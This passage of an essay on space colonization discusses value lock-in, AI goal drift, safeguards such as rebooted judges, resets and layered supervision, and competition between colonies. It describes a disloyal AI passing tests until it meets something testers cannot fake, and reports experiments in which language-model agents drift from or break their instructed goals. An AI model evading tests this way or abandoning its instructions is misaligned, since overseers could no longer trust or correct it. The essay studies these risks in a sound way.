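He also argues, by the same logic as the billion-colony calculation, that a single group that escaped control and kept expanding could cancel out every success in controlling the others. The danger would increase with the number of colonies, the distances between them and the power of their technology. A ban keeps all three low, or at least keeps everyone where the government can monitor them.

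Over a long enough time, however, a ban is also likely to fail, even if escapes are rare. If the chance that somebody escapes is 0.1% per century, the total chance is about 1% over 1,000 years but more than 99.99% over a million years. A ban that lasts only until the rules are ready is therefore much easier to defend than a permanent one. One of Hanson's readers observes that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea, and asks what kind of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever. An AI might watch every launch site more reliably than human guards watch a border, but it would be a nightwatchman at home, with the same surveillance and the same risk of a bad code.

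A ban also leaves the rest of the galaxy empty. Hanson notes that this would put a civilization at a great disadvantage if it ever met aliens who had kept expanding, although he suspects that a danger perhaps a billion years away would not much concern the authorities. A hostile AI from within the civilization could pose a threat sooner. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* warns that AI systems under human control might never settle space, leaving its resources to any hostile AI that escaped. A ban would leave such an AI unopposed in the rest of the galaxy, where nightwatchmen could otherwise have been guarding every settled star.

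## Whether locked values survive learning

A nightwatchman guarding a colony and settlers whose founders locked their values before departure both have to keep learning without changing their goals. Error correction keeps a stored file intact, but it cannot prevent changes that come from processing new facts correctly. If a colony's machines study new kinds of minds for a thousand years and end up caring less about suffering, there would be no flipped bits for a vote among backup copies to repair.

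Finnveden and colleagues accept this, and think the danger depends on how an AI system holds its goals. Engineers might give it an explicit utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, and keep it separate from what the system learns. New facts would then change the system's predictions but not how it scores outcomes. Human values, by contrast, seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, which people revise as they learn. If AI systems are similar, nobody could be confident that experience would never shift their goals.

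People's goals change with hunger, age and social pressure, probably because such changes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Designers could leave these causes of drift out of an AI system, but it would still have to learn.

### When a goal no longer fits the world

Even a separate utility function can fail, because its designers have to write it using the concepts they have at the time. If the agent replaces its ontology (its model of what the world contains), its goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

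In his example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Until it translates its goal into the new terms, it cannot tell which states of the region are good.

Physicists have a newer definition of temperature, based on energy and entropy, that usually gives the same readings as the older one, but not always. By the newer definition, atomic nuclei in a magnetic field can be hotter than any ordinary object while the crystal around them stays cool. Two colonies that translated the goal differently could both claim to be following it.

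De Blanc tried to automate the translation. His test agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five. A program searches for the mapping between the two models that best preserves the effects of each action and what the agent sees. The best mapping from ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third places, so the agent would still go to the right-hand end.

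A goal about the middle of the corridor would be harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third place from the left, the same mapping would give the fourth of the five places a full score and the third only half. The agent would then go to the fourth, which may not be what its programmers meant. "Prevent suffering" is probably more like the third place than the end of the corridor, since nothing in the world marks exactly where suffering begins.

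De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The search also found several different mappings from different starting points, so two colonies would have to start it identically to be sure of the same result. Defining the goal by the agent's inputs, such as a thermometer reading, would avoid the problem because inputs do not change with the agent's theories. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers care about the region itself, and the agent might tamper with the thermometer.

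### Remedies for drift

Finnveden and colleagues propose several ways for an institution to stay loyal even if individual AI systems sometimes drift. The first is the stored mind, rebooted as an unchanged judge for each difficult question. Only the facts it needs for the case can corrupt such a judge, and three signs would suggest that they have:

- Its ruling plainly contradicts the recorded values.
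- A less-informed copy hears an accurate summary of its reasoning and is confident that it has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken.
- Its ruling depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

For example, an informed judge might conclude that a colony's mining programs suffer but are too useful to switch off. A fresh copy could object without knowing anything about mining. Presenting the arguments to several copies in different orders would expose the third sign. The colony could not try every order, since ten arguments can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways, but it could try a large sample.

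The systems that do the daily work need other safeguards. Every night, the colony could reset a system that checks air filters to a tested state. A system that designs a new reactor can't be reset this way because it has to remember years of work, so supervisors who know less about the project would approve each new design. They might miss a subtle change in the system's values but could still reject a catastrophic design. If several such systems drifted at random, a majority vote would outweigh the few that had changed, but it would not help if the same argument persuaded them all.

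Supervisors would also test the workers in simulated situations, but a disloyal system could behave well until it saw something the testers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorize. An old colony's long history would also be hard to fake. Supervisors might therefore have to inspect a system's internal workings. They could watch for a change of goals without reading the argument that caused it, which would protect them from being persuaded too.

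Finally, a colony could refuse to consider questions that seem to corrupt its judges. It would fall back on a safe option and use simple AI systems to block the troublesome argument in future. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy or stop all technological change, but it might then fail to recognise a new danger. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would refuse to reflect on their values. They add that AI systems may matter morally, in which case constantly resetting and testing them could be a moral catastrophe.

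With all these options, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

### What works in an isolated colony

For a complex goal, Finnveden and colleagues tentatively prefer a central interpreter to which every other system is loyal. It could study hard cases thoroughly, and the other systems would consult it in unfamiliar situations. If each part of the institution interpreted the goal for itself, the parts would be more likely to acquire slightly different values and come into conflict. But Finnveden and colleagues recommend centralization only as far as the speed of light allows.

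| Remedy | In an isolated colony | Between colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Rebooting an unchanged judge | Works if the judge travels with the settlers | Judges may hear different evidence |
| Resetting workers | Works | Does not make new training match |
| Layered supervision | Works if the top supervisors stay loyal | Home cannot intervene in time |
| Briefing copies differently | Works, but only with the colony's own records | Other colonies' evidence arrives late |
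| Refusing dangerous questions | Works, at some cost in knowledge | Warnings travel no faster than light |
| Asking a central interpreter | Works if the interpreter is local | Answers take years or never arrive |

Almost all the remedies therefore still work in isolated colonies, because each colony can carry its own interpreter. But delay rules out a single interpreter for all the colonies. A thousand colonies would have a thousand interpreters, which started out identical but may rule differently. Finnveden and colleagues' reason for preferring a central interpreter applies to them too.

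Suppose the founders' code forbids running any program that is more likely than not to suffer. Two colonies 1,000 light-years apart use the same kind of mining program, and each wakes an identical judge to rule on it. Before seeing any local evidence, both judges put the chance that the programs can suffer at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

1. Colony A has found that the programs avoid damage even when this costs them a reward. Its judge thinks this finding is six times as likely if the programs can suffer, so the odds become 6 to 4, or 60%. It bans the programs.
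2. Colony B has found that the programs stop avoiding damage when engineers change an unimportant label. Its judge thinks this finding is six times as likely if the programs cannot suffer, so the odds become 1 to 24, or 4%. It allows them.
3. After 1,000 years, each colony receives the other's records. If the findings are independent, they cancel out, and both judges return to 20%. Colony A lifts its ban.

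Neither judge's values have drifted, since each would have ruled as the other did if it had seen the other's evidence. An agreed procedure for settling differences would work well if both colonies reported honestly. But colonies beyond each other's causal horizon would never receive each other's records, so their rulings might differ forever.

The records may not restore agreement even when they arrive. During those 1,000 years, colony A may have made its existing programs citizens, so its judge would have to decide whether to take away their rights. Colony B may have run trillions of the programs and come to depend on them. The colonies' workers, trained to anticipate their judges' rulings, would have learned opposite habits. If suffering proved to be several processes that occur together in humans but separately in the programs, the colonies might also have translated the founders' word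 for it differently.

### Experiments on goal drift

Present-day AI agents offer some evidence about how easily experience changes what a system pursues. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. Each model's instructions were either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. The model then received news reports and emails that pushed it towards the other goal without directly ordering it to switch. The drift score, averaged over 20 runs, could range from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift).

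With simply worded instructions, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling them to ignore the competing goal greatly reduced the drift. In a harder test, the models pursued profit temporarily and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's investment decisions showed no drift in 240 runs, some of which had a temporary phase of more than 90,000 tokens (fragments of text). But in the hardest conditions, it sometimes failed to sell all its old shares.

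Arike and colleagues found that text length alone explained little of the drift. The models seemed instead to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

Newer models did better in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the other models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the test. Most models recovered better in a second simulation, in which they prioritized emergency room patients. A rebooted judge could face a similar problem if the officials who wrote its briefing had already drifted.

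An agent's existing values can also pull it away from its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks and an instruction to put one value above another, with ten runs per condition. When the instruction put efficiency above security and comments in the code argued for security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth task. It drifted much less when the instruction favoured security. A founder's code might therefore be safer if it agreed with the values an AI system had already learned in training.

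The closest experiment to the two judges is in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* by Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), who questioned models before and after the models debated, read or did research. After ten rounds of debate, 54.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs about moral dilemmas and safety had shifted. Grok 4 showed a 27.2% shift on political questions after reading texts from the opposing side. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by only 1.7% when it chose its own sources. The models' actions changed too, though not always by the same amount. Two copies of a judge could therefore reach different conclusions just because they had read different libraries.

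Resetting a system may not help if it keeps its memories. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed a model's description of itself from cautious to decisive and let it store memories while it acted on the new description. Its score for decisiveness rose from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the cautious description but left the memories, the score fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the change remained. The experiment used only five evaluation tasks and one family of models, but it suggests that a reset has to erase memories too, including useful ones.

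According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), telling acceptable adaptation from drift is an open challenge with no standard test. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an agent that has lost its goal from one that still has the goal but no longer connects it to the right objects. A colony could repair the first failure by restoring the goal from a file. The second is closer to an ontological crisis, and an intact file would not be enough to repair it.

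### From hours to millions of years

These experiments cover at most a few dozen decisions by each agent, and even much larger ones would leave great uncertainty about drift over a million years. Suppose 1,000 agents each ran for 1,000 hours, about 114 years of combined experience, and none drifted. If drift occurs at a constant rate, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 cases in 114 years, or one every 38 years. A rate just below that limit would still produce about 26,000 cases in a million years.

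To be 95% confident that an agent had less than a 1% chance of drifting in a million years, testers would need about 300 million years of combined experience without a failure. A million software copies running a thousand times faster than humans would accumulate that much in under four months. But each copy would have lived for only about 300 years, so the test could miss drift that takes 10,000 years to build up. Testing a single mind for a million years of its own experience would take 1,000 years at that speed. A patient singleton could wait that long, but the testers would still have to imagine what the mind would encounter around another star.

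Drift in today's models doesn't prove that values can't be locked. Newer models didn't drift under pressure that made older ones drift, and none of these experiments used the full set of judges, resets and supervisors that Finnveden and colleagues propose.

### Whether reflection leads to the same values

Colonies might stay united without locked values if careful thought led them all to the same conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues mention two ways this could happen. One is moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. Separate colonies might discover these facts as they discover the same mathematics. The other is *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the idea that an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose, so each has a reason to promote the others' values as well as its own. Distant colonies might then adopt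 similar compromises without communicating.

If either is right, a society that keeps reflecting could not lock in whatever values it chose, but its colonies would have less to disagree about. Colonies that refused to reflect would keep their original values. The worst case for unity may therefore be that some colonies revise their values in response to arguments that others reject as dangerous.

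Experimental evidence for convergence is limited. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents different statements of values, such as openness to change or conservation, and restored the statements before every session. The agents wrote different kinds of programs and performed differently. When the agents could revise their own values, the best scores fell and the worst rose. This narrowing is weak evidence that their values converged, because agents with different values can get similar scores and all of these agents used the same underlying model.

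Before departure, founders could run a better test by giving many copies of a mind the same arguments in different orders, keeping the copies apart for thousands of subjective years, and comparing their conclusions. The founders could worry less about isolation if the copies agreed, but if the conclusions depended on the order, separate colonies would probably diverge too.

### Hanson's doubts about lock-in

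Hanson's objections to superorganisms also apply to locked values. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a mind's values may not be cleanly separable from the rest of it, and their long list of remedies supports his point that keeping values uniform takes a lot of effort.

His worry about rot also suggests that, after a million years of adjusting its AI systems with every ruling, a colony might find them as tangled as old software. A full reset would remove useful adjustments along with the tangles.

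Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution could use very inefficient safeguards because it could stop anyone from using more efficient, less loyal AI systems. This is plausible on one planet, but across many stars, a colony that abandoned the safeguards might outgrow its neighbours before anyone could intervene. Hanson described this kind of selection in 1998.

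## Whether competition between colonies would restore selection between groups

A singleton suppresses competition between groups, but that competition would return if colonies could outgrow one another. It would favour well-run colonies over decayed ones only if colonies differed in lasting ways that their daughter colonies inherited, and if those differences affected how fast they grew or settled new stars. There would also have to be enough generations of colonies for the faster growers to make up most of the total. Hanson (2008) bases his forecasts about space settlement in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* on similar assumptions, namely that settlers' "personalities", meaning their goals and habits of behaviour, vary enough and stay stable over enough generations.

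### The Price equation

The Price equation separates the effect of competition between colonies from the effect of decay inside them:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a colony's level of cooperation, from 0 to 1, and w is its growth factor, its size after one generation divided by its size before. A bar marks an average over all colonies, and Δ marks a change over one generation. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when more cooperative colonies grow faster. The last term averages (E) the changes in cooperation inside colonies, giving more weight to colonies that grow more.

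Suppose two colonies are the same size, but one has a cooperation level of 0.9 and a growth factor of 1.3, while the other has a cooperation level of 0.5 and a growth factor of 1.0. Exploiters become more common within both, so cooperation falls by 0.02 in each.

1. Average cooperation starts at 0.7, and the average growth factor is 1.15.
2. The first colony is 0.2 above the average in cooperation and 0.15 above it in growth, and 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. The second is below both averages by the same amounts, which also gives 0.03. The covariance is therefore 0.03, and dividing it by 1.15 gives a between-colony term of about +0.026.
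3. Cooperation falls by 0.02 in both colonies, so the within-colony term is −0.02.
4. The net change is about +0.006.

Average cooperation therefore rises from 0.700 to 0.706, although it has fallen in every colony. The gain is temporary, however. If the growth factors stay the same and cooperation keeps falling by 0.02 per generation, the average changes like this:

| Generation | Share of the population in the more cooperative colony | Average cooperation |
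|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 57% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 74% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 93% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 99.5% | 0.50 |

After four generations, most people live in the more cooperative colony, and its further growth no longer makes up for the decline in cooperation inside it. Competition could keep cooperation high only if new differences between colonies kept appearing, for example because some daughter colonies were better run than their parents.

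The average can also rise without any colony improving. If two colonies were beyond each other's causal horizon, the better one would raise the average by having more descendants, but the worse one would carry on as before because it would have no rival to learn from or fear.

### Locked colonies have nothing to select

If the founders made every colony identical and kept them that way, the covariance would be zero, and selection between colonies could not correct any decay that the lock failed to stop. If cooperation still fell by 0.02 inside each colony, the average across colonies would also fall by 0.02. Anyone who wants both locked values and the discipline of rivalry therefore faces a dilemma, because perfect locking removes the rivalry that was supposed to maintain cohesion, and the lock must then prevent internal decay by itself.

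Finnveden and colleagues think a lock could do this. But if the colonies' institutions decayed anyway, as Hanson fears, identical colonies might all do so in the same way, and none would be in a better state to replace the others.

An imperfect lock does not avoid the dilemma. Suppose locking makes both the differences between colonies and the decay inside them ten times smaller. The between-colony term falls a hundredfold, to about 0.0003, because the covariance multiplies differences in cooperation by differences in growth, and both have shrunk tenfold. The decay falls only tenfold, to 0.002, so competition would offset about an eighth of it. Without the lock, competition offset all of the decay at first.

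After 20 generations, average cooperation would still be higher with the imperfect lock (about 0.67) than with the rivalry it replaced (about 0.50). Rivalry is therefore a poor reason to leave values unlocked, unless colonies keep producing large new differences.

Founders might try to get both benefits by locking the colonies' values but letting their methods vary, much like the internal ecology of societies that Bostrom suggests. Two colonies could share every goal but organise their courts or factories differently, and the less successful one could copy the other. Copying would be much quicker than waiting for the better colony to outgrow the worse one, and a delay of a few years would hardly matter if institutions took centuries to decay. But the founders would have to separate values from methods, and Hanson doubts that anyone can do this easily.

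### Hanson's race for the frontier

If nobody locks the colonies' values or restrains their expansion, competition may select for something other than good government. Hanson worked out the consequences in his 1998 paper on the cosmic commons. He imagines settlers who spread between "oases", such as stars, by launching "seeds" that land, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. He makes several assumptions:

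- Nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases, so the first seed to land takes the oasis.
- Settlers' values vary or can mutate, and each colony is free to act on its own.
- Technology has stopped improving.
- The expansion has gone on long enough for the fastest settlers to dominate its outer edge.

The last assumption relies on frontier selection, which is the tendency of the outer edge of settlement to be filled by whichever colonizers spread fastest. Each colony chooses how long to stay at its oasis and how many seeds to launch. It also chooses their speed, how far they fly, and how well they can survive collisions, which Hanson calls hardness. In simplified form, the number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next oases is

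G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources it can spend on seeds, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive. If seeds fly a distance x at speed v after the colony has spent s years at its oasis, each generation takes s + x/v years. The frontier therefore advances at an average speed of x/(s + x/v).

For example, seeds that fly 100 light-years at half the speed of light take 200 years to arrive. If each colony spends 50 years growing before it launches, the frontier advances 100 light-years every 250 years, or at 0.4c. A lineage that launched after 40 years would advance at about 0.417c. After a thousand generations it would have crossed 100,000 light-years, the width of the Milky Way, arriving 10,000 years before its rivals.

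A colony that launches earlier can produce fewer seeds. But if G, the average number of seeds per colony that survive to found another, were 2, colonists could launch a little sooner or aim a little farther, lose more seeds, and still keep their numbers up. Any lineage that did this would pull ahead, so G would keep falling until it reached 1. Hanson concludes that this is the average at a stable frontier, which means that if each colony launches a thousand seeds, an average of 999 are lost.

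Such high losses make hardness valuable. If every light-year carries the same risk, making a seed twice as hard reduces the odds against it to their square root, so odds of a trillion to one become a million to one. Hanson calculates that a million of these seeds would be worth a trillion ordinary ones, as would a thousand seeds that are twice as hard again. Colonists would put their wealth into harder seeds rather than comfort.

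Frontier colonists would launch seeds only once their colony's growth began to slow. While a colony is still growing fast, the extra seeds it could launch by waiting more than justify the delay. Settlers who fall behind find many oases already taken. They accept poorer ones, stay longer and send more seeds, but keep trying to catch up.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The settlers would use up whatever supported fast growth, then abandon the region. Resources that take a long time to exploit, such as most of a star's light, might remain almost unused. The settlers would also waste resources on reaching each star slightly sooner, when those resources could have supported lasting civilizations.

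Hanson leaves out slower waves of settlers with different values, and says later work should consider property rights and other coordination between colonies. A second wave from the same starting point, moving at 79% of the first wave's speed, would fill about half the first wave's volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that a similar set of assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years.

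He also describes how a singleton could prevent the race. If a strong central government gave all colonists nearly the same personality, and each colonist stopped neighbours and descendants from deviating, that personality could determine the pace of settlement. The crucial period begins when competitive settlement becomes possible. At first, richer and more advanced ships from home could overrun deviant colonies. Once growth and innovation near home slow, ships that leave later have no such advantage, and the home government can no longer threaten or reward the frontier. If this conformity breaks down after that point, a race could start that nobody can stop.

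### Speed and cooperation

Frontier selection favors speed, and favors cooperation only when it increases speed. Hanson thinks cooperation sometimes would, because settlers who ignore each other waste seeds by aiming at the same oasis, while a cooperating group could assign each seed its own target and keep outsiders away. He calls such a group and its line of descendants a "thread". Threads that cooperated better would slowly take over more of the frontier.

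Biologists have found similar effects in models of spreading populations. Korolev (2013), in *The Fate of Cooperation during Range Expansions*, modelled the spread into empty territory of cooperators and of defectors, who benefit from the cooperators' work without contributing. He assumed that selection favours defectors less where the population is sparse, as experiments with yeast suggest. The sparse edge therefore contains a larger share of cooperators. Under some conditions the cooperators break away because they spread faster than the defectors can invade from behind. Under others the two groups spread together, and the defectors slow the cooperators down but spread faster than they could alone.

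The advantage may last only while there is empty territory. *High cost enhances cooperation through the interplay between evolution and self-organisation* raises this objection to earlier models and offers a way around it, in which selfish individuals can create the empty space that cooperators expand into. Badly run colonies might do the same for their neighbours if they collapsed and left their stars free.

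Selection between colonies would also depend on whether cooperation helps them expand or only grow faster. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* compares bacteria that cooperate to swarm into new territory with bacteria whose cooperation only makes them multiply faster. In simulations of 48-hour competitions, the swarming cooperators could still take over completely. The faster multipliers lost because defectors kept gaining on them after their groups had filled the available space. By analogy, a colony could keep its advantage if cooperation let it settle more star systems, but it would gain little in the long run if cooperation only let it fill its own system a century early.

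Even then, the cooperation would be within colonies or threads, and the singleton needs cooperation between them. For the singleton, competition among its colonies is within-group competition. Suppose all colonies have agreed to expand at 0.3c and one secretly expands at 0.4c. It will gain stars at the others' expense, and even more if its members work together perfectly. Selection would make colonies like it more common. Rivalry could thus produce well-run colonies while breaking up the singleton.

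Most settled space would eventually lie far behind the frontier, where selection for speed matters less. Hanson expects the people there to descend mainly from settlers who stayed when the rest moved on. A lineage can leave a few people at each oasis and barely slow down, and he thinks those people could usually hold the oasis against later arrivals. Selection works only weakly against this habit, so the character of these regions would depend largely on the arbitrary ways lineages chose who stayed. The regions might be full of life, but the race to the frontier would not have made them well governed.

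### Racing near the speed of light

The race becomes more wasteful as ships approach the speed of light. *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization* describes probes that gather material and copy themselves without stopping. It contrasts them with a plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which one solar system sends an inert probe to settle each reachable galaxy. If an inert probe reached the middle of a galaxy 10,000 years before a fleet of self-copying probes, it could claim at most about 4% of the disc before the fleet, already spread out, arrived across the rest.

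These probes could carry whole societies that worked to make them faster. But to bring anything they picked up to their own speed, they would have to throw other matter backward with equal momentum. Later arrivals would find this exhaust hard to use. The post concludes that if each colonizer follows its own incentives, a large share of the reachable resources, perhaps most, will become rocket fuel.

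A commenter objects that going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes an enormous amount of energy for very little gain. The kinetic energy does rise by a factor of about 3.5, while a trip of a million light-years becomes only about 9,000 years shorter. Detours to collect fuel could easily take longer than that. The post's author replies that probes might stop rarely enough to keep a high average speed, and would then compete to make fewer stops. On a trip of a billion light-years, the same increase in speed would save about 9 million years, so the extra energy might be worth using on very long routes.

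Waiting for better probes would avoid much of this waste, but a comment on *To reduce astronomical waste* points out that a civilization staying home to do research may find the surrounding space taken. Its faster probes would overtake the early ones farther out, but it could not know in advance whether the research would succeed.

The winner of a race to settle the universe might not be the best-run group. Sandberg (2018) finds in *Space races* that if two groups from the same species race and each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources completely pre-empts the other. He also finds that groups benefit from expanding slowly nearby first, then using the resources they gather there to travel far at high speed. If he is right, an early lead could decide the outcome before selection favors better institutions.

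Long direct flights would also leave few generations for selection to work on. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, any star is only two steps from home, a flight to its galaxy and another within it. Hanson's frontier needs many more steps, which is why he assumes in his 2008 chapter that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage.

### Whether patient colonizers can keep up

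Shulman replied to Hanson in 2012 by imagining a contest between two neighbouring civilizations. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill the universe with people living rich, happy lives, and the "Locusts" only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and then start creating happy lives.

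The Eudaimonians' probes would need a few extra instructions about when to stop racing and what to do next. Every probe already has to carry the software of a capable AI, astronomical maps and a vast technical library, and Shulman estimates that the instructions might add a billionth to the data. The data would be a small part of a probe that also needed engines, factories and shielding, so he suggests that the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a delay of less than four days at close to light speed.

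If the reachable universe were infinite, even this tiny disadvantage would eventually decide the contest. But the expansion of space limits settlement to some billions of light-years, and over that distance, luck would matter far more. Suppose random events such as collisions make each side's arrival time vary independently with a standard deviation of 1,000 years. If both sides start together and travel at nearly the speed of light, the results after 10 billion light-years are:

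| How much slower the Eudaimonians are | Average delay | Chance that they arrive first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | 4 days | 49.9997% |
| 1 part in a billion | 10 years | 49.7% |
| 1 part in 10 million | 1,000 years | 24% |
| 1 part in a million | 10,000 years | practically zero |

Shulman's conclusion therefore holds even if the instructions require a thousand times more resources than he estimated. It would fail if acting on good values slowed the voyage itself. Settlers who spent an extra year at each of 10,000 stars checking for suffering or consulting their neighbours would fall 10,000 years behind. To keep pace, the Eudaimonians have to postpone nearly everything that makes them different from the Locusts.

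Colonies that value happy lives would also have to waste some resources to compete. They would dismantle a solar system for fuel if doing so let them claim even slightly more galaxies, because those galaxies could support more happy lives. But they would stop once few unclaimed places remained, and would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached. If error correction also made mutation as rare as Shulman expects, the selection Hanson describes would have little new variation to act on.

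Hanson accepted the argument in a comment, provided that the patient colonizers control a large share of the initial frontier and compete as aggressively as everyone else until they have fallen too far behind to matter. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient. His answer is persuasive if the self-control can be locked in, but otherwise some probes might keep finding reasons not to stop racing yet.

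Another commenter listed further requirements, including that settlers can defend the systems they capture and that somebody pays for probes with such generous instructions. The commenter also worried that the probes might suffer during the expansion. Shulman thought travelling probes would have little room for computation, so their suffering would be small compared with the happiness created later.

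If capable agents can pursue the same strategies whatever they ultimately want, values have no effect on growth, and the covariance between the two in the Price equation is zero. Locusts would then not outcompete a decent singleton, but competition would not remove cruel colonies either, since a patient torturer could expand as fast as a patient Eudaimonian. Competition might still remove incompetent colonies. Anyone who hopes that rivalry will improve colonies' values, or fears that it will ruin them, is assuming that values affect growth.

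Writers disagree about how close the contest would be. In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for disadvantages that good values might have even after people had learned how to give AI systems the right goals. Carlsmith argues that values such as preventing suffering may be inherently less competitive than those of "locust-like" agents that seek growth and power for their own sake. One commenter estimates that doing nothing about such agents would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, and would want serious precautions unless space combat strongly favoured defenders.

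*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* describes it as trivially true that space settlement selects for some values over others, but leaves open how much this matters. It considers selection both within and between civilizations, and describes Shulman's story as thought-provoking but "far from unassailable". The effect may depend on which values are competing. Colonies that wanted to fill distant galaxies with happy people would behave nearly the same as colonies that wanted to conquer them, at least at first. Colonies that wanted to leave most stars untouched would claim far less space, however capable they were.

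### Competition as a check on bad judgment

Rivalry may also help colonies think clearly. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano contrasts competition, which pushes people toward whatever wins, with deliberation, through which they work out what they want. He would like AI systems to compete on people's behalf and keep them safe while they deliberate, so that the need to win does not change people's values. The Eudaimonians do something similar by racing now and leaving the use of their resources until later.

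Yet Christiano finds the separation somewhat frightening, because competition gives people a sanity check on their ideas. A community that kept its wealth whatever it believed could spend enormous resources on projects that nobody really liked. In a reply to the post, Wei Dai suggests that people may have learned to reason as well as they do only because of competition, as groups that happened to find better ways of judging evidence conquered others or led them to imitate. Without this pressure, standards of reasoning might drift like fashions. Christiano replies that he sees little evidence for widespread permanent decline, and Dai concedes that direct evidence would be hard to find.

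Dai thinks people could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value by deliberating badly. Christiano guesses that they might lose 10% through mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% through ones that are harder to avoid. He thinks pressure from competition might halve the first loss but would do little about most of the second. On his figures, the right kind of rivalry would save roughly 5% of the future's potential value, which is worth having but might not be worth a race that used up most of the reachable stars.

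Another commenter on the post asks how people could keep deliberating together if competition sent their ships out as fast as possible, some to places that could never communicate again. Christiano expects strong global coordination before settlement begins, and estimates that each year of delay would reduce the future's value by only about a billionth. He also suggests keeping competition where it is safe. For example, states could compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars.

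Colonies a few light-years apart could compete for migrants if migrants were willing to choose between them using news several years old. But the winners could not be rewarded with unclaimed stars, because every colony would then have a reason to reach them first.

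## Whether separated colonies would fight

A singleton's break-up will lead to war only if one colony has a reason to attack another and expects to gain more than it loses by attacking across several light-years. Colonies can compete for unclaimed stars without fighting, and those that want different things may leave each other alone.

### Torres's argument from difference to war

Émile Torres, a philosopher who then published as Phil Torres, argued in the journal Futures in 2018 that settling space would probably lead to such wars. Torres summarised the argument in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). It has four steps:

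1. *Divergence.* Settlers adapt to different planets and redesign their own bodies and brains. Over time they become separate species with different emotions, languages and religions. Some may doubt that the others are conscious, and so see nothing wrong in harming them.
2. *Mutual fear.* A colony cannot be sure that its neighbour's weapons are only for defence, so it arms too, which alarms the neighbour. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. It can end in war even if both sides want peace.
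3. *Anarchy.* Thomas Hobbes's remedy for such fear was a "Leviathan", a state strong enough to keep everyone else from fighting. Torres thinks distance rules this out. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need about 82 years to reach the star Gliese 581, and Earth would wait another 20 to hear that it had arrived.
4. *Failed deterrence.* With billions of possible attackers, a victim might not know whom to punish. Defences have also often lagged behind new weapons. A colony that merely expects an attack some day therefore has a reason to strike first.

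States on Earth often keep the peace without a world government. Some theorists credit democracy, since democracies seldom fight each other, and others credit trade. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres replies that nothing guarantees colonies will be democratic or trade with each other. That is true, but it shows only that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war. Torres then argues for delaying settlement as long as possible, on the principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

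Philosophical Disquisitions rejects this kind of caution, because far-fetched disasters could be used to forbid almost anything. The essay also argues that isolation makes conflict less likely. Hobbes's trap requires scarce resources and a threatening neighbour who could take them, and colonies would have little reason to think about a neighbour 200 light-years away with which they share no resources.

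### Deudney's warning about the Solar System

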